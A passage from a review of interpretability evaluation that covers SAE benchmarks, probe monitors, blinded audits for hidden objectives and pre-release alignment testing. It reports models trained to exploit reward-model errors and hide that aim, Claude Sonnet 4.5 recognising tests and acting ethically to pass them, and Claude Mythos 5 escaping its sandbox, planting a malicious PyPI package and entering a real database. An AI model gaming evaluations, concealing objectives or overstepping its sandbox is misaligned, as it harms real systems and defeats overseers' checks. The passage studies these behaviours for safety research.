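ARC's account fails this standard because nobody can use it to calculate that the network is right 95.3% of the time. It would be a respectable result by the usual standards, since it includes named neurons, a plausible algorithm and a working imitation.

### Description length

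Surprise accounting resembles an older idea from statistics, minimum description length, which prefers whichever model gives the shortest complete description of the data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model.

For a sparse autoencoder, the model is the dictionary, and the data are the activations it has to reconstruct. The measure penalizes a dictionary that reconstructs activations simply by giving each one its own latent, because such a dictionary is very long.

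In an invented example, a million activations each contain 768 numbers at 8 bits per number, or 6,144 bits per activation. An ordinary dictionary has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Naming an active latent takes 15 bits and giving its strength takes 8, so each activation needs 736 bits. Storing the dictionary, spread over the million activations, adds about 200 bits to each, for a total near 940. The cheating dictionary, which has one latent per activation, needs only 20 bits to name the active latent, but storing it adds 6,144 bits per activation, so the total is larger than the raw data. The ordinary dictionary also needs bits to correct its errors, but its total stays below the raw data unless the corrections take more than about 5,200 bits per activation.

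We can also use description length to choose between dictionaries that differ only in how finely they split things. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, choosing one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 bits, and choosing one of three colours and then one of three shapes takes the same number, 2 × log₂ 3. But the dictionary of combinations has nine entries to describe, while the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has six. If strengths don't vary, the dictionary with separate entries such as "blue" and "square" gives the shorter description.

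Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend this from dictionaries to whole explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its faithfulness by the length of the corrections it needs. Because the true network is available for comparison, they set a maximum error and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum of the two lengths. The explanation must be detailed enough to rebuild each part it covers, not just the final output. Otherwise someone could describe every part as "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. They acknowledge that complexity depends on the reader, and instead use a measure of the network's structure that a computer can minimise.

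Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formalise when two networks share an interpretation and give conditions based on how similar the networks' representations are. These conditions could show whether an explanation carries over to another training run, but not how much of either network it explains.

### What each number rewards

| Measure | What it rewards | How someone could game it | Size of network so far |
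|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | A tight bound that is cheap to prove | Use more computation or cleverer algebra without understanding more | One-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights |
| Surprise accounting | A few facts that make the behaviour unsurprising | Ignore alternatives when counting the bits for each fact | Trained network with 32 weights |
| Competing with sampling | Accurate averages for little computation | Put answers in the explanation, or hide sampling in the estimator | About 330,000 random weights, or 32 trained ones |
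| Description length | A short description with small errors | Choose a code in which the preferred explanation is short | Any dictionary, but only for the activations it rebuilds |

GPT-2 small, by comparison, has about 124 million weights. The numbers also measure different things. A tight bound on accuracy explains how often the network is right but not which mistakes it makes. An explanation can compete with sampling even if no one can read it, and ARC expects its explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". Such an explanation might be all an engineer needs to get a failure rate, but it would be of little use to someone who wants to learn from the network.

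### Are the standards too strict?

These standards may never be relevant to a model with billions of parameters if 432 are already too many. ARC itself raises this objection to proofs, and responds by giving up the guarantee while keeping the number. It defends AlgZoo differently, arguing that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully must first be able to understand these networks. ARC also considers matching sampling easier than full understanding, and partial success could help with rare failures.

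The reply is convincing against anyone who claims to be close to a full explanation of a language model. However, a network's size may be a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The trained network has 16 hidden neurons, while ARC's tidy solution to the same task uses 22, so the trained network may be hard to explain partly because it has too few neurons. A larger network might be easier to explain per neuron, though nobody has shown this with any of the measures above.

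More seriously, the standards could be too lenient about the behaviour that matters most. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation has limited room. If researchers optimise it to account for the network's good performance, it may leave out scheming, which contributes nothing to that performance. A rare trigger such as "2024" would be easy to leave out. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, when the structure first appears. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that the group now had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most of these questions. Researchers could test these answers by training a rare trigger into a small network and checking whether the estimated failure rate rises, without giving the estimator any example of the trigger.

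## Comparing interpretability with simpler methods

An explanation can be useful without covering the whole network, but to judge how useful it is, researchers have to try the same task without it. If a filter built from SAE latents catches 90% of harmful requests, but a simple probe on the same activations catches 95% with no more false alarms, the filter's result is no reason to train an SAE. The probe is the baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat. Other common baselines are prompting (telling the model in words what to do) and fine-tuning (training its weights further on examples). In 2025, three large comparisons tested SAEs against such baselines, and the SAEs mostly did worse.

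### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text and for steering a model towards mentioning it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept, which another language model had helped to write.

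One of the simplest baselines is the difference in means,

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

To detect the concept, researchers multiply an activation h by this direction (h·w). To steer, they add a multiple of it (h + αw).

A judge model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a model can't score well by only repeating "Golden Gate Bridge". For detection, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

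| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
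| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection disappeared when the researchers used the labelled examples to choose the latent, so the published labels caused much of that deficit. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

### Where SAE probes should have had an edge

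There is little need for an SAE when a probe can be trained on plenty of clean data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for harder conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents might help. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They ran these on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard types of classifier trained on the raw activations.

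The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of five baselines would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and scored both choices on separate test data. Choosing on validation data matters because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some that win by luck.

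With ample data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with one class as rare as 5%. They also didn't beat logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when up to half the labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered inputs, SAE probes generally did worse than logistic regression. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English prompts, but only 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French.

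In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

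A linear probe scored 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 under the new conditions. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Around 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost some relevant information. Under the new conditions, a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAEs.

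Smith and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAEs failed to learn. The result is also weak evidence of how much an SAE could outperform a baseline on a harder problem, because the baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. Still, together with failures elsewhere, it led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, before the team turned more broadly to proxy tasks.

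### How a weak baseline creates a success

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues had not found an advantage, and they looked into why. Their probes used only the last token of a prompt, whereas Anthropic's used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When they switched to Anthropic's method, their SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

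But now the SAE probe could use the whole prompt and the baseline only one token. The researchers therefore added a baseline that learns which tokens matter (through q) as well as what to look for in them (through v):

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), with weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ·q).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. With this baseline included, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets, so more than half of their apparent wins depended on an unfair comparison. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once they worked harder on the baseline. But pooling doesn't explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the conflicting studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

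One of AxBench's own baselines may have been weak. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported a steering score of 0.914 for LoRA fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) chosen by its results on other concepts. The original LoRA score was about 0.64, and prompting had scored 0.70–0.73 on the same model. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but fine-tuning probably ranked below prompting partly because it hadn't been tuned well enough.

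### Better latents for steering

SAE researchers replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it, and find that few do both. To find the second kind, they score each latent by strongly activating it while the model reads "In my experience," and checking whether the tokens that its direction promotes become more likely. Scoring a latent takes one run of the model and no labelled data. They then discard low-scoring latents and steer with the rest.

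| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter helps, but less than comparing the first and third rows suggests. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun, it raised the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement between those rows appeared in the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's higher score.

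The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods had to handle all of them. A good average on the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a missing one. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raising a quality threshold increased one method's gain over the unsteered model from 96% to 119%, only because this excluded concepts the method handled badly.

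In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", to choose and label latents. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents did about as well as AxBench's LoRA figure. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. The concepts differed from AxBench's, and the method needs labelled data, which removes one of the advantages of an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to a model and consider it useful for testing whether a label is right, not for production.

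Careful selection has therefore moved SAEs from far behind to roughly level with an undertuned LoRA, but they still don't outperform prompting. Other kinds of steering have done better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use an SAE and instead learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a different strength at each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, although prompting was still better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions.

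### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they all concern one kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher names a concept before acting on it. A supervised method can learn that concept directly, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about it than the original activations. In other tasks, the researcher wants to find the concept, and an SAE's dictionary supplies thousands of candidates.

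The best evidence for SAEs comes from generating hypotheses about text. In one case, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable latent does less harm here than in a monitor, because once it has suggested a concept such as "surprise", researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and stop using the latent.

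This result does improve on the baselines, but it is about datasets, not a model's mechanisms. Peng and colleagues' second example, the discovery that Claude plans its rhymes, does involve a mechanism, but that study didn't compare its method with a simpler one.

Researchers also need to compare interpretability with simpler methods when they use it to make discoveries. SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues notice that only the harmless half of their training data contained questions, a flaw they might otherwise have missed. Removing such flaws helped the linear probe as well as the SAE, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded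 most to punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without an SAE.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) ran a more direct test with 720 models trained to make decisions by hidden rules. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict others. When the model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input matters raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The rules were decision trees over the fields of a query, which suits gradient methods well, so SAEs might do better on vaguer concepts. But a task clearly doesn't suit SAEs just because the rule to be found is unknown.

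### Cheap probes as monitors

The linear probe that outperformed SAEs is also a way of reading a model's internals, and it has turned out to be useful. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that a company may double its costs if it monitors every conversation with a second, equally capable model. A probe uses activations the first model has already computed. If each activation vector has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion.

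Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the probes cost-effective but fragile. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which are common in real use, and the researchers spent much of their effort fixing this.

Anthropic combined a probe with a separate classifier. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. In such a two-stage system,

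average cost = cost of the probe + p × cost of the classifier,

where p is the share of exchanges that the probe passes on for a closer look. If the probe is nearly free and p is 1%, the cost falls about a hundredfold.

On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combined system could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using 100 times less compute. The researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Part of the benefit arose because a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. This comparison meets the standard that SAEs missed, because it holds the false alarm rate fixed and shows that the combined system needs less compute than a serious alternative.

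### Whether a good probe explains anything

A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. In AxBench, the linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts about equally well (0.940 and 0.942). Neither steered well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well as the probe. A detection score therefore doesn't show which direction, if either, the model uses. A method can also steer well but detect poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality* describes a small trained adapter that scored 0.867 at steering Gemma-2-2B but only 0.571 at detection, not far above guessing.

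Harmful intent is a similar case. Smith and colleagues think their near-perfect probe may combine many separate cues, such as violence, profanity and the style of a jailbreak. If so, it would work very well as a monitor, but we would learn little from it about how Gemma decides what to refuse. Finding out whether Gemma's decision depends on the signal the probe detects would require intervening on that signal.

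Engineers learned that the Gemini probes failed on long prompts by testing them on long prompts. An explanation of the mechanism would be useful if it could predict such a failure before anyone collected the data, because the probe's own score can't.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether an SAE would improve its monitor for cyberattack requests. Before anyone sees results, it should choose the task, how many false alarms it can tolerate, and the smallest improvement that would justify using the SAE. Otherwise researchers can try tasks until they find one on which the SAE does better than simpler methods.

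The company should then give every method the same labelled examples, the same tokens of each prompt and a similar amount of tuning. The baselines should include a probe that can read the whole prompt, a prompted model and a fine-tuned classifier. The comparison should also include the cost of training the SAE, although the company can spread that cost over all the tasks for which it will use the SAE. If the company finds flaws in the data by using latents, it should train all the methods on the corrected version and record the discovery as a separate benefit.

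The final test should use languages, prompt lengths and jailbreaks that were not used in development, and it must be hard enough for the best baseline to make mistakes. All methods must be tested on the same cases, and if the SAE has no suitable latent for a concept, that counts as a failure. The company can then compare its best system with and without the SAE, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, because a method that performs worse on its own may still catch cases that the others miss.

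Researchers searching for unknown concepts can't name them in advance, but they can agree beforehand on how to confirm a finding. One team could search with an SAE while another spends the same number of hours using prompts and ordinary probes. A third team could then test all the suggestions on new data without knowing which team made each one.

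## Finding hidden problems in models

Investigators who look for a problem in a model usually don't know what it is, or whether there is one. A blinded audit tests this kind of search. One team trains a hidden property into a model, and other people, who don't know the property, try to find it. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals. The investigators succeed only if their answer matches what the first team did, so finding parts of the model that look meaningful isn't enough.

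### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known blinded audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, rates highly. The researchers generated documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It also began to exploit errors that it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

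Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data.

The other three teams had both the weights and the data, so the fourth team's failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data helped, since some of the documents described the errors openly. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed, and nobody can repeat the audit with people who already know the answer.

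### Auditing agents and AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, and in July 2025 an Anthropic team had agents audit the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either on conversations with the confessions edited out or with a stricter method that also penalised the original confessions.

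The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
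| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The second, which makes the model write the user's messages, was especially good at exposing a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor used that clue. None of the tools that use internals helped expose this behaviour.

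Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same milder training, the tools changed the success rate by about one percentage point. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

SAEs gave little benefit on average but made a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, it noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. With either of two assisted prompting tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

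### Good evidence that auditors fail to use

A tool can produce accurate clues and still not help the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. When an auditor investigated a model that cheated on coding tests, SAE latents pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the specific trick. Confirming that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than guessing the answer from the clue, so a tool's score when tested alone can overstate its value to an auditor.

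Agents also neglected tools or followed them too closely. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. Auditors with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without, and half of them used those questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries. A more capable auditor might close part of this gap, since the researchers used Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time.

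The success rates leave out false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and nine of an auditor's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. In practice, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses, and the model might have no serious problem.

Internal tools did better in other audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. These agents outperformed baselines on an intentionally misaligned model and could succeed without the model's training data, so they didn't depend on finding a revealing document. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method needs a copy of the model from before the problem arose, which a developer may have but an outside auditor often won't. Sheshadri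 and colleagues cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Whether implanted problems resemble real ones

Researchers implant most of these behaviours by training the model briefly on one narrow subject, whereas a problem from ordinary training could develop gradually alongside everything else the model learns. Narrow training can leave an obvious trace. Researchers look for it by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations on thousands of unrelated web passages, then decoding the result into words. If those words concern the implanted behaviour, an auditor can find the behaviour without understanding much about the model.

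Narrow training can also make a model harder to audit by damaging it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 models from *Pando*, the test of hidden decision rules in which several internal tools gave no reliable benefit. The released models' conversation scores were 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. New models trained on the same rules with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored significantly higher on both measures. The logit lens also tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

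In 19 small models from another collection, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of *Pando*'s disappointing results may therefore be due to damage to the models. But these are only correlations, and a training method could separately affect a model's general knowledge and how well the logit lens works on it.

Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

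W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained.

At q = 1 the model has the full implanted behaviour, and at q = 0 it has none. An intermediate value can keep much of the behaviour while undoing some of the damage. This makes the test fairer, but even a model that is hard to tell from the original could differ from one that acquired a problem naturally, because the implanted behaviour could still occupy a small, separable part of the network.

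Implanted behaviours can therefore look realistic from the outside, but nobody knows how closely their internal mechanisms resemble those of natural behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in these games carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. A tool that fails on a healthy, well-made model organism has a real weakness, but a success rate of 58% in these games can't be used to estimate the rate for a commercial model.

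### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Researchers don't know in advance what problems a real model has, and the model may notice that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

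Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the activations that represented this recognition. One of the simplest methods worked best. The team used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as the direction, and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model ran.

With this steering, Sonnet behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of task. The team needed only a direction that affected Sonnet's recognition of tests, not a full account of how that recognition works.

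### A revealed tendency or a side effect?

The 8% may reflect a tendency to misbehave that Sonnet suppressed during tests, or the steering may have disrupted Sonnet's judgement and created the bad behaviour. AuditBench shows that the second can happen. When researchers steered its models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and auditors wasted time on the false leads.

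Researchers can check for general damage by steering with random directions of the same strength. Suppose a model misbehaves in 80 of 1,000 tests when researchers subtract the test-recognition direction. General damage probably explains little of that result if random directions produce 5 cases, but it may explain most of it if they produce 70. Random directions aren't a complete control, because the chosen direction might also affect something specific, such as caution. Researchers should also check whether steering makes the model misbehave more in situations that it didn't take for tests even before steering.

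Evidence from a different method would help more. The researchers could make the tests more realistic and run them without steering. If the model then recognises fewer tests and misbehaves in the same ways as the steered model, steering probably revealed an existing tendency. They could also steer model organisms whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Steering should bring out the usual bad behaviour in a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but it should not make a model that behaves well everywhere misbehave.

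Even a successful check wouldn't show that the model misbehaves 8% of the time in everyday use. That figure could be too low because the steering only partly removed the recognition, or too high because alignment tests contain far more temptations than ordinary conversations do. The result is stronger evidence that the original 0% was misleading than that any particular rate is correct.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and confirmed them with independent methods. This internal evidence showed that a good test result might not carry over to situations the model believed were real. A reader of the transcripts would have missed this, whereas Sonnet's behavior had at least raised suspicion.

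### What internal evidence added to the Mythos 5 investigation

In 2026 Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.

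In its written reasoning, Mythos repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted this as the model's belief. The later investigation concluded that Anthropic should not have based such a strong claim on the model's own statements.

The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident Mythos had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators then edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. When they added signs that the target was real just before Mythos committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, it acted outside its sandbox, the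 closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of runs. A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop uploads by the original route.

Anthropic examined the model's internals with natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The investigators gave more weight to concepts that both tools indicated. The results were weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

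Internal evidence made a modest contribution in this case. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, and the edited transcripts gave clearer evidence of what drove the actions. But better internal evidence would be valuable, because the new monitors Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed this incident. The reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

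The problem also differed from those in most blinded audits, where the model has a secret objective that an auditor could name in a sentence. Mythos instead interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and this tendency varied with the context. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic searched the model's training for a single root cause and didn't find one.

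### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

One well-checked example is enough to show that a model has a problem, but showing that it has none requires covering every kind of problem and every situation in which one might appear. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in the Mythos incident. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

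Repeating a test helps only with problems that the test can trigger. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of its 43 runs. If all 43 had been clean, its true rate could still have been as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. After n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. That limit would apply only to this challenge, and only if the model behaved the same way outside it.

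An audit's success rate determines how reassuring a clean result should be. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious hidden problem, and s the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises false alarms, then

probability of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that a model has a serious hidden problem is 10% before an audit. The best AuditBench tool found the hidden behaviour 58% of the time. If an audit with that detection rate found nothing, p would fall to 4.5%. On the hardest models, the average detection rate over all tools was 22.2%, which would lower p only to 8%. Lowering p to 0.1% would require an audit that catches about 99% of serious problems. Repeating an audit helps less than running independent ones would, because an auditor that misses a behaviour once will often miss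 it again for the same reason.

Internal tools could improve on this if they detected a problem without anyone finding the prompt that triggers it. But researchers would still need to know how often the tools miss problems that arise naturally, and so far they can measure the miss rate only on problems they have implanted.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that such problems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of those models.

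Each of these arguments alone supports a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For instance, if Claude models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, the assessments of both earlier and current models could be wrong. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected.

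METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

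The review is itself limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions stayed the same. A separate agreement gives METR wider access for the security incidents, including to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

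More access would let outsiders check Anthropic's evidence, but they would still need a way to judge how much it proves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model could score well on alignment benchmarks only because training has taught it to do well on them. A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that the relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

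## Judging progress across the field

A field makes progress when researchers can build on earlier results without redoing them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where doing so would have been risky. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A reader of only one of the original papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

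### What the proposed standards require

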